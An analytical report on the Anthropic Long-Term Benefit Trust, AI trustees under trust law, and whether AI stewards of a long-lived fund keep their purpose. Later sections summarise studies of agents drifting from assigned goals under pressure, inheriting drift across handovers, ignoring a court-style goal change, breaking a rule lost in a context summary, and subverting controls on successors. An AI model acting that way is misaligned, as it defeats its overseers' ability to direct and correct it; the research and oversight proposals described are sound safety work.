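Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Its strength depends on how many votes it requires. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an unofficial source, gives a threshold of 75 per cent of most voting stock until November 2025, and an alternative based on the votes of founders and preferred stockholders. Anthropic intended the required majority to grow as the trust gained power, so it should be higher after that date.

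A high threshold offers little protection if a few allies hold most of the votes. Amazon and Google were once an obvious concern because they are large investors with commercial reasons to overrule the trustees, but their Class N shares normally carry no votes. Since the listing, the alliance between founders and employees matters more. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them to overrule the trust together, with employees probably voting through Class E stock, which exists only for votes on a few special matters. The employees' consent is a real check if they joined Anthropic because of its mission, but many also own shares that could lose value if the trust delayed a product.

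Outsiders have had trouble assessing these rules. On 7 October 2026, loops reported that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Anthropic's charter contained no mechanism for stockholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. In the same post, loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents immediately, but expected that they might come out as part of the listing. For the trust's first three years, then, the public had to rely largely on summaries by the company and its lawyers. This is a serious weakness in an arrangement meant to earn public confidence, because a single clause about voting thresholds could decide whether the trustees have any independent power.

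The listing may help. Gadinis expects investors to ask more questions and the company to answer them, partly because securities law requires disclosure and partly because the company wants investors to trust it.

Delaware law lets the trust continue indefinitely, but a large enough majority could end it at any time.

### Too little power or too much

Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the published details were not enough to rule this out. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove their powers may never use those powers against the stockholders' interests. This criticism still largely applies after the changes of 2026, although founders and employees now matter more than outside investors.

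Mowshowitz has a different concern, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The membership in October 2026 supports this. The trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The first trustees, by contrast, included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. People from outside the field may be better at resisting its assumptions and noticing ordinary misconduct. But they will need expert help to decide whether a model is safe to release, and if that help comes mainly from Anthropic, they will find it hard to disagree with the company.

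Fried and Reiter agree that trustees may do too little, but worry just as much that trustees will do too much. They study companies that take investors' money and then let self-appointed "guardians" sacrifice some of the profit to a mission. They count only three: Anthropic, OpenAI, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They exclude Patagonia because it has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk because the foundation that controls it depends on its profits.

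When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had tried to prevent.

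In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and most of the directors left. Several researchers known for their concern about safety later left, some to start competing companies.

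Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can harm both investors and their own mission. That is plausible, but two failures are not enough to show how often it happens. Their judgement on OpenAI also depends on how safe the company would have been if its directors had done nothing, which nobody can know. The OpenAI case is better evidence that legal power has practical limits. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a company whose staff were ready to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty in a serious dispute with the founders, whatever the trust agreement allowed.

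Anthropic has responded to the charge that the trust is too easy to overrule by calling it an experiment. The company wanted to prevent anyone from getting around the trust when the stakes were high, but thought that such designs are rarely right on the first attempt. An error in a permanent structure could last for decades, so someone needed the power to correct it. The rising threshold was meant to make corrections harder as the technology became more powerful. Fried told Gioino that the kill switch makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal will push the company in a certain direction but not too far.

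Anthropic is right that a new institution needs some way to be corrected. Its choice of who should have that power is harder to defend, because most of the people who could vote to overrule the trustees would also profit from doing so. A court could instead approve changes after hearing from someone who represented the public, though investors might have refused to fund the company on those terms. Fried and Reiter expect few firms to adopt guardians unless investors can remove them. They also doubt that guardians at one company would do the public much good, since competitors could pursue whatever that company gave up.

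### How much three years can show

The trust has shown that a purpose trust can hold real voting rights in one of the world's most valuable companies, and that investors will buy shares in such a company. Its trustees have not yet shown that they will use those rights when doing so is expensive. Fried acknowledged in June 2026 that the arrangement was untested, and the share structure has changed again since.

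A lack of public conflict is hard to interpret. The company might be consulting the trustees early and dropping plans they would oppose, in which case the trust is working out of public view. Or the trustees might be accepting whatever the company proposes. A published disagreement would be more informative, as would a director whom the trustees appointed despite the founders' objections and who then changed an important decision.

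Fried told Gioino that others might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. That could be too short a trial, because Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their disputes in private for about two decades before their arrangement collapsed. The coastal fund would have to last almost four times as long before its first beneficiary was born.

The fund also could not rely on this trust for protection, even if its AI came from Anthropic. The trustees oversee the company for humanity's benefit and would owe no particular duty to one city. If Anthropic withdrew the model or changed its behaviour, the fund would have to depend on its own contract and enforcer.

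Its founder could still borrow the idea of making changes harder over time. For the first ten years, while people who know the founder's intentions are probably still alive, the protector could correct administrative mistakes after notifying the enforcer. After that, such changes could require the Royal Court's approval. The founder should publish the whole deed from the start, including the rules for changing it, so that residents and engineers can find mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

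## Whether an AI can hold the office of trustee

Every trustee described so far has been a person, or a company that people run. If an AI will choose all the coastal fund's investments and grants anyway, the founder might reasonably ask why a trust company should hold the title and collect a fee. Lawyers have discussed AI trustees since 1992, when no computer could have done the job.

### Solum's thought experiment

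*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) used the trustee's office to examine whether an AI could be a legal person, meaning something that can have its own legal rights and duties. Legal persons can usually own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the law has at times given rights or duties to temples and ships. Solum chose a practical job because a court needs to know whether a machine can do the work and what happens if it does it badly, while philosophers can argue endlessly about whether it really thinks.

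In his story a program takes over in three stages:

1. It helps a human trustee to run many simple trusts. It places investment orders, pays beneficiaries and files tax returns, but the human makes the final decisions.
2. It becomes a better investor than people are. Founders start telling trustees to follow its advice, because trusts whose trustees overrule it tend to do worse. One human can now look after tens of thousands of trusts and spends almost no time on any of them.
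3. A founder names the program itself as trustee, to save the human's fee and avoid the risk of theft or foolish interference.

Solum thought the second stage was probably lawful already. Trustees may not hand their job to someone else without authority, but a founder can waive that rule, and a court might treat the program as part of the trust's terms. The third stage was new, and the leading American summary of trust law at the time did not provide for it because nobody had tried to appoint software as a trustee. The summary allowed people, government bodies and companies to be trustees. It even allowed children, although a Virginia court had once removed one from the office.

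The obvious objection is that a program cannot be held responsible for its mistakes. A careless trustee has to make good the loss, and a dishonest one may go to prison, but a program owns nothing and cannot be imprisoned. Solum replied that it could be insured against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human. Insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, but the program he imagined was incapable of stealing, so there was nothing to deter. He admitted that this would not satisfy people who think punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve, or teach others to take the office seriously. But the same difficulty applies to companies, which the law accepts as trustees.

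The point about insurance still holds, but the point about theft is less convincing now. Solum conceded in a footnote that an AI that was intelligent enough might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AIs. Developers now train AI systems instead of writing out all their rules, and they cannot guarantee that a system will never break the law. Deterrence therefore matters again, and it is unclear what penalty would deter a model.

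Critics also doubted that a program could exercise judgement. Solum pictured a will that orders the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and a program that keeps buying them at bargain prices after the revolution makes them worthless. A trustee must also decide what is fair when meeting one beneficiary's sudden need for income would shrink another's inheritance. It must decide when to settle a lawsuit, which Solum noted people often do badly. A trust's founder could write terms that avoid most of these decisions. But trust law has no separate class of trustees for easy trusts, so an AI that qualified for one trust would qualify for all of them, and would have to be competent in general.

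The Russian bonds are no longer much of an obstacle, since a current AI system would notice a revolution and suggest other investments. Solum also considered a compromise in which the AI serves as trustee and a human takes over hard decisions. He argued that the AI would still be the real trustee, and compared it to a friend of the founder who runs a trust for years on the understanding that someone else will replace him if there is litigation. If no lawsuit comes, nobody would say that some unknown lawyer had been the trustee. This is convincing where hard decisions are rare. In the coastal fund, however, hard decisions such as whether to build a wall now or save for people born in 2180 are the ordinary work, so a human who took them over would be running the fund.

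### What the law allows now

An AI still cannot be a trustee. Murphy explains that most American states accept only individuals and certain institutions, such as banks and trust companies. Nobody can sue software or hold it liable, and regulators cannot supervise it as they would a bank.

The concept of a legal person does not permanently exclude AIs, however. Liebman (2026) describes the dominant theory in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*: a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. A legislature could create a new kind of legal person by statute, as legislatures did with companies. Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could grant legal personhood to an AI with self-awareness and agency, which could then serve as a company's director or manager.

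Several American states have taken the opposite approach, starting with Idaho in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment, but lets existing companies keep theirs. AI was a somewhat secondary concern, since the sponsor had also warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside weather and astronomical objects. Its definition of legal personhood covers the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of individuals. A Utah court therefore could not give an AI even the limited legal status of a company, and could hardly accept one as the trustee of a simple trust.

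Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists North Dakota as a fourth state with a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban from the bill before passing it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill seems to have stalled, though its sponsor told HPPR that he may bring back some of his ideas.

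A bill in the Ohio Legislature would bar an AI from serving as a company officer, director or manager. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would do the same and extend the bar to similar roles in any legal entity.

Supporters of these measures mostly want to keep people accountable. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". That is a serious concern in trust law, because a trust company facing a $20 million claim would benefit if the trustee were a program with no money. AI Frontiers argues that an AI with its own property would have something to lose, which might give it a reason to obey the law. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such incentives would work, and that a powerful AI could use property rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. The Regulatory Review suggests that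 a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Supporters would lose little by accepting an expiry date, since the ban would still apply today.

### Brown's case against AI trustees

The American bans would not bind a court in Jersey, whose trust law is closer to England's. Brown argues from English law that an AI can never be more than a trustee's assistant:

1. A trustee must exercise judgement with care and is personally accountable for how he does so.
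2. Statute lets trustees delegate some functions, but it assumes that the delegate is a legal person who can bear responsibility.
3. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot hold or exercise a trustee's discretion.
4. The law should stay this way, because a trustee's duties call for moral and contextual judgement that AI lacks.

The first three steps are a convincing account of the law and have practical consequences. Brown adds that an AI's recommendation does not count as the advice English trustees must obtain when investing, because the adviser needs a licence. A trustee who consulted only an AI could therefore be in breach of duty even if the investments did well.

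The fourth step is weaker. Brown relies partly on *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), which requires trustees who sell property to seek the best price but lets them refuse the highest bid for a good reason, such as doubts about whether the bidder can pay. He expects an AI to choose the highest bid. A crude program would, but a more capable system could also consider the bidder's finances. Brown offers no test in which an AI gets such a case wrong.

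His argument about conscience is stronger. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a landlord refused to renew the lease of a market for a child beneficiary, so the trustee took the lease for himself. The court made him account for the profits, because the rule against profiting from the office had to be strict. It is hard to see how a court could appeal to a program's conscience in this way. A trust company has no conscience either, but it has directors whom others can shame, dismiss or sue.

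American law may leave more room for delegation. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that most states have adopted, lets a trustee delegate investment to an "agent" and doesn't define the word. The trustee must choose the agent carefully, set limits and review its work. In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski finds nothing in the act that excludes AI and concludes that it can probably serve as an agent under real supervision.

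That reading could leave nobody to sue. In *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005), a Pennsylvania court held that trustees who choose and supervise an agent properly are not responsible for its investment decisions. This is tolerable with a human adviser, who owes a duty of care under the Act and can be sued for breaching it. If the AI itself were the agent, a careful trustee would not be liable, and neither would anyone else. Treating the company that supplies the AI as the agent would be safer. Palkowski also notes that trustees should not delegate core discretionary decisions, especially about who receives money, so even on his reading an AI could probably invest the coastal fund but not choose its grants.

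### The case for artificial fiduciaries

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li argues that company boards need directors who are independent of the managers they supervise, and that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have not produced enough of them. Li expects an AI to be more independent than a human director. Li also draws on law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. If the same is true of directors, an AI qualifies when it achieves the law's purposes for the office, whether or not it has human feelings. Li therefore urges Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, to allow AI systems as independent directors, with duties of care and loyalty adapted to them.

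The claim about independence is the doubtful part. An AI has no friends among the managers, but its developer may want the company's business and can change how the AI behaves. Li accepts that AI directors could be biased, opaque or so impressive that other directors defer to them, and for that reason would seat them beside humans. This is a safeguard on a board, because the human directors can outvote the AI and a court can hold them to account. An AI serving as sole trustee would have no such colleagues. Li's argument therefore supports putting an AI on a committee of the coastal fund much more strongly than it supports letting the AI hold the office alone.

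Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, thinks an AI could be an acceptable trustee, even of a trust that gives the trustee wide discretion. According to Brown's summary, Reyes would have human "protectors" assist the AI and would use contracts to deal with programming errors. But a contract claim usually belongs to whoever bought the software, and an AI trustee might have to sue its own developer.

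Brown and Reyes disagree partly about ability, which researchers can test. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, ran an early test with thousands of labels built from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time was right in 78 per cent of cases, the previous release in 73 per cent, and a 2020 model in 27 per cent, which was worse than guessing. All three models are now obsolete, so the figures mainly show how quickly the ability appeared.

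Nay hoped that legal standards would make better instructions than detailed goals. He imagined a client who asks an AI to make sure she has enough wealth to retire on. She ends up rich on paper, but she cannot sell her investments without destroying their value. An instruction to act as her fiduciary might have conveyed what she wanted. But trustees who embezzle usually know the rules, so a high score on a test of fiduciary duties would not settle whether an AI should hold the office.

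### An AI trained to speak for the founder

Murphy proposes a more personal AI, which learns a founder's views from his writings and his answers to hypothetical cases. Murphy and a colleague, David Hirsch, call it settlor-trained AI. To get round the ban on software trustees, they would make a limited liability company the trustee, with an operating agreement that binds its human manager to follow the AI. In milder versions, the AI advises a human trustee, shares decisions with human co-trustees, or acts as a trust director or protector. Murphy compares the AI to a living version of the letter of wishes, the informal guidance that founders often leave for their trustees.

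Even if an AI perfectly predicted what the coastal fund's founder would have written, its prediction would not carry his authority. Under the ruling in *Grand View*, a real letter he wrote in 2030 could guide the trustee but could not change the purpose of the trustee's powers, and a predicted letter can hardly have more authority than a real one.

The founder could instead write into the deed that the trustee must obey the AI. The AI's authority would then come from the deed and would not depend on how good its predictions were. Solum suggested that a court might treat the program as part of the trust's terms. In that case, anyone who updated the program would in effect be amending the trust, perhaps without asking a court or a protector, but if nobody could update it, the trust would still be using a model from 2026 to choose flood defences in 2101.

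The predictions are also hard to check. While the founder is alive, developers can hold back some of his answers and see whether the AI predicts them. After his death they can't get new answers to compare with its predictions, and the most important questions will be ones he never considered. A living founder could also visit the city, listen to engineers and change his mind, while an AI that relied on his old emails might repeat opinions he would have given up.

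Murphy presents the human manager as a safeguard against hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes produce. But she can correct the AI only if she is free to refuse its instructions, and then she is the one deciding. The operating agreement has to specify whether she may refuse. A sensible version would let her refuse any instruction she believed would break the trust and require her to report it to the enforcer.

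If the AI orders a ruinous investment, the beneficiaries can sue the company, since it is the trustee. But limited liability generally protects a company's owners and managers from its debts, so a company with $1,000 in the bank is not worth suing. To hold the manager liable, the beneficiaries would have to show that she had done something wrong herself, and she would reply that she had followed the agreement. Some states might not accept the company as a trustee, if they limit the office to individuals, banks and trust companies. Making the AI a director or protector does not help much, because people in those offices normally owe duties that software cannot owe.

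The personhood bans probably leave this workaround open. AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not address whether AI agents can run a company, which is itself a legal person. The Ohio and Missouri bills might block the workaround if a court decided that an AI was the real manager because the official one had to obey its orders.

Founders also have selfish reasons for caution. Murphy warns that if a founder keeps too much control through the AI, the trust may become part of his taxable estate or lose its protection from creditors. The training data could also become evidence in a dispute, and his children might then read what he wrote about them.

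### Who would pay for the coastal fund's mistakes

Suppose that in 2050 the AI favours a $12 million pumping station, relying on a flood map that any competent engineer would have known was out of date. The station is under water within a year, and the enforcer sues to recover the money.

| The AI's role | Who is liable | Who actually pays | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Trust company, if it was careless in accepting the advice | Trust company or its insurer | It checked the advice properly, so there was no breach |
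| Deciding | Trust company, as if it had made the decision itself | Trust company or its insurer, which may then claim against the developer | The deed or local law excuses a trustee who follows the AI |
| Office-holding | The AI, if the law allowed it | An insurer | The policy is too small or excludes the loss |

If the AI were an adviser, the enforcer would ask what the trust company did before it signed. If the company's staff never looked at the map, the company should repay the $12 million. If they hired a good engineer who made the same mistake, the company has probably met its duty and the fund bears the loss, as it would with a human adviser.

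The deed needs more careful drafting if it gives the AI the deciding role. Under Brown's account of English law, a trustee stays responsible whatever tools it uses. But if the deed ordered the trust company to follow the AI, the company would argue that it had only done as the founder asked. The deed should therefore state that following the AI is no defence, and allow the company to refuse to follow it. The protector had to consent to a grant of this size, so he might also be liable if he approved it without making inquiries. The company's contract with the developer should let the company recover losses caused by a fault in the AI.

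If the AI were the trustee itself, it would control up to $203 million by 2050, assuming returns of 3 per cent above inflation and no earlier grants. None of that could pay the damages, because it would already belong to the fund. The enforcer would have to claim on an insurance policy or sue the developer over a defective product. A $10 million policy would cover most of this loss, but only about 1 per cent of what the fund might hold by 2101. A court could remove the AI from office, but that would not recover the money.

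The coastal fund should therefore give the AI at most the deciding role, with a well-capitalised trust company that accepts full liability in writing. The company will charge more for this and want its own engineers to check the AI's larger decisions. These checks would move the AI partway back towards the advisory role, which the founder should probably welcome.

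## Whether an AI would keep to its purpose across decades

A trust company that accepts full liability can repay a loss once somebody notices it, but purpose drift may never produce a noticeable loss. If the coastal fund's AI gave slightly more weight to living residents each year, every grant would look reasonable beside the previous one. By 2090 the fund could be serving the wrong people while its accounts still balanced. Trust law has remedies for a trustee who departs from the trust's purpose, but judges developed them for people, and they rely on facts about people that may not hold for an AI.

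### What the remedies take for granted

A human trustee fears liability and disgrace, but an AI has no money or career to lose. The trust company and the AI's developer do have money and reputations to lose, so some of the deterrent remains, but companies mainly fear scandal. Residents in 2045 could cause one, unlike people born after 2100, so a developer worried about its reputation would have reason to make the AI more generous to the living.

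In court, a barrister can also ask a trustee why he bought certain shares, compare his answer with his letters, and ask again later. An enforcer could ask an AI the same question a thousand times in different words. But a model composes its explanation when asked, and that explanation may not describe what led to the decision.

Removing an AI looks easier than removing a human trustee, since the trust company could switch it off in an afternoon, but replacing it is difficult. The new model may come from the same developer, and it will start from its predecessor's files. A human successor can be liable for ignoring old mistakes and so has a reason to look for them, but a new model will look only if someone instructs it to. After 30 years of AI management, the trust company may also have no employees who could run the fund until a replacement is ready.

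Finally, the remedies rely on trustees dying or retiring, which forces someone new to review the trust. Developers usually retire a model within a few years, so the coastal fund would change stewards far more often than a family trust does, though people might not treat each new model as a new trustee.

The fund could lose its purpose if a model gradually departed from it during a long task, or if a new model failed to pick it up from the old one. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities.

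### Drift during a long task

A language model works from its context, which is the text available to it at any moment: its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier actions. Training shapes the model's general behavior, but it would get the coastal fund's particular purpose mainly from its context.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test that later researchers have reused. They had a model manage shares for an invented firm and gave it a single goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step of the simulation stood for three months. The model then came under pressure to pursue the opposite goal. News articles described competitors doing better, and stakeholders sent unhappy emails, but nobody ordered the model to change course.

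The researchers measured drift by what the agent bought. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares when left alone, and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

The test covered four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20 runs of each version. When a brief instruction set profit as the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When it set low emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instruction added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". A founder could not easily copy that wording, because a deed that requires an AI to balance the interests of residents in 2101, 2150 and 2200 gives it several goals.

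In a harder version, the agent first pursued the opposite goal, as a step towards its real one, and then had to switch back. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 simulated quarters and a context about as long as a short novel. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

Agents drifted more by inaction than by action. They often bought the right shares after the switch but failed to sell the wrong ones. The bank in *Nestle* similarly neglected to review its portfolio. An enforcer who examined only the coastal fund's new grants would miss this kind of drift, so she should also ask which old commitments the AI has left in place.

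Pressure was most effective when it appealed to the models' helpfulness. An email arguing that the agent could help pension funds by relaxing its goal worked better than a blunt demand. The coastal fund's AI would receive such messages for as long as it operated, many of them from residents with real troubles, but none from anyone born after 2100. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a related imbalance in coding agents, which abandoned some instructions much more readily than others, depending on how well the instruction fitted the model's values, how much pressure the agent faced and how much context had built up.

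Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents drifted because the instruction was too far back. They filled the gap with a single token repeated to the same length, and this produced little drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, most models drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that an agent tends to copy whatever it has been doing, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A steward that treats its last decision as a precedent could drift much as the Barnes Foundation did.

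The simulation was simple, with two opposed goals. The pressure was heavier and more persistent than most real agents would face, and the 16 simulated years involved far fewer decisions than a real fund would make.

An instruction can also disappear. An agent that works for months produces more text than a model can take in at once, so its software periodically replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether standing rules survive this. In one example, an agent has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, so it refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. The software then summarises the conversation and leaves out the rule, and the agent sends the contract the next time someone asks.

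Chen tried nine such rules on seven models, in 189 sessions for each condition:

| What the agent had in its context | Sessions in which it did the forbidden thing |
|---|---|
| The rule in full | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation that included the rule | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| A summary, with the rule copied back in afterwards | 0% |

One summary therefore removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from zero for one model to 59 per cent for two others. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and when they could run to 300 words, the violation rate was only 7 per cent.

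Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Most of the coastal fund's safeguards are arbitrary rules. A model would not guess that grants above $5 million need a protector's consent, or that it must freeze large grants while the protector's office is empty. These rules should stay permanently in the AI's instructions, where the enforcer can confirm that they remain. Copying a rule back took only about 47 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. These steps protect the wording of the purpose, but a steward can still come to interpret it differently.

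### Drift from one model to the next

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters under ordinary pressure. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini manage the portfolio for 30 quarters, during which it drifted. A newer model took over for the next ten quarters, with the original instruction and the full record in its context.

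Several models that had resisted pressure on their own now drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift they had inherited. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but some recognised the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder handover, after 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. A new model at the coastal fund might likewise choose sensible grants but keep paying for a marina its predecessor had started.

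Another experiment tested the opposite fault, which is failing to change goals when instructed to. The researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. The Royal Court could therefore approve a new purpose for the coastal fund and find the AI still serving the old one. Menon and colleagues point out that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. A founder needs a steward that ignores a persuasive email but obeys a court order, so it would not be enough to test only whether the steward resists changes to its purpose.

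The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure from messages and patients' deaths to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after a handover in this test, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Fidelity is not the same as good conduct, though, since many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first.

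Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and each hospital experiment only five, and every choice had a fairly clear right answer. They also chose a weak predecessor that had already gone wrong, so their results measure how well a successor recovers after taking over from such a predecessor rather than how often an ordinary handover loses the purpose. Developers have since released stronger models than any tested, and those may recover more reliably.

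### Fifty handovers

Nobody has measured how often an ordinary handover would fail, but failures would have to be very rare for the purpose to be likely to last a century. If the coastal fund adopts a new model every two years, it will go through 50 handovers in that time. If each one has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the purpose, the chance that all 50 do so is about 61 per cent (0.99^50).

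If an independent check caught and corrected nine in ten failures before the new model took over, the chance of an uncorrected failure at each handover would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance that the purpose survives the century would rise to about 95 per cent. The chance that it survives to 2101, after 37 handovers, would be 69 per cent without the check and 96 per cent with it.

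| Fidelity at each handover | No check | Check catches half | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

A good check therefore does as much to preserve the purpose as using a model that fails a tenth as often. The calculation is also less damning for AI than it first appears, because human trustees can fail too. If each trustee served for 20 years, a century would need only five handovers, but with a 90 per cent chance of preserving the purpose at each one, the chance of preserving it through all five would be 59 per cent.

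The most important assumption is that handovers succeed or fail independently of one another. This is unlikely, and the error could go either way. If one developer supplied every model and used similar methods throughout, the handovers would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where one success guaranteed all the others, the purpose would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving. Shared causes can therefore make 61 per cent too low for a single fund, but they would also make many funds with the same developer fail at the same time.

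Inherited drift, by contrast, lowers the chance that the purpose survives. A small departure enters the records, the next model treats it as a precedent, and a larger departure becomes more likely. If the failure rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent after the first 25 handovers, the chance of survival without a check would fall from 61 to 47 per cent.

The check must also be independent of the steward for the 95 per cent figure to hold. A checking system built on the same model might catch nine in ten ordinary errors but hardly any of the serious ones.

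The calculation also assumes that a purpose is either intact or lost for good. It may instead fade by degrees, and a later model may recover it by rereading the deed. The failure rate will probably change as training methods do, and the checkers may grow careless after 40 uneventful handovers. The calculation leaves out drift while each model is in service. Replacing the model every five years would cut the number of handovers to 20 and raise the chance that the purpose survives without a check to 82 per cent, but each model would have longer to drift and would be more outdated by the time it was replaced.

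The trust company can rehearse a handover to an AI, which is hardly possible with a human trustee. It could give a candidate model the deed, the files and a few years of invented decisions to make, then repeat the exercise with different cases. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successful rehearsals in a row would be only about 5 per cent, so a clean run would be good evidence of a lower rate. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 consecutive successes. The method works only if the rehearsals resemble the real job and someone can recognise a failure.

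### What an enforcer of an AI would need

Under the terms suggested earlier, the coastal fund's enforcer could see the AI's records, test a copy of it and ask a court to halt or replace it. In 2026 several AI developers gave outside evaluators some of this access, but the evaluators were assessing the risks of the developers' own models, not enforcing a trust.

She would need original records because even an honest organisation can misdescribe its own evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR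 access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An enforcer would want similar access to the coastal fund's AI, since a polished justification for a grant may leave out the actual reasons for it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company wanted evaluators who understood how tests can go wrong and who held no Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

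METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

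White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report on 4 December. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep material from the public does not justify keeping it from a body whose job is scrutiny. The coastal fund's deed should adopt that distinction. The developer could ask the enforcer to leave trade secrets out of her published findings, but the enforcer and the court should see everything, and a judge should settle any dispute about what to withhold.

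OpenAI's arrangements are closer to a series of short inspections. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months within agreed limits on access. Apollo may explain those limits publicly.

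Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or on their successors. This matters for any line of AI stewards, because an outgoing model that briefed, tested or helped to train its replacement could pass on its own version of the purpose. At the coastal fund, the outgoing model should supply its files but have no part in choosing or testing the next one.

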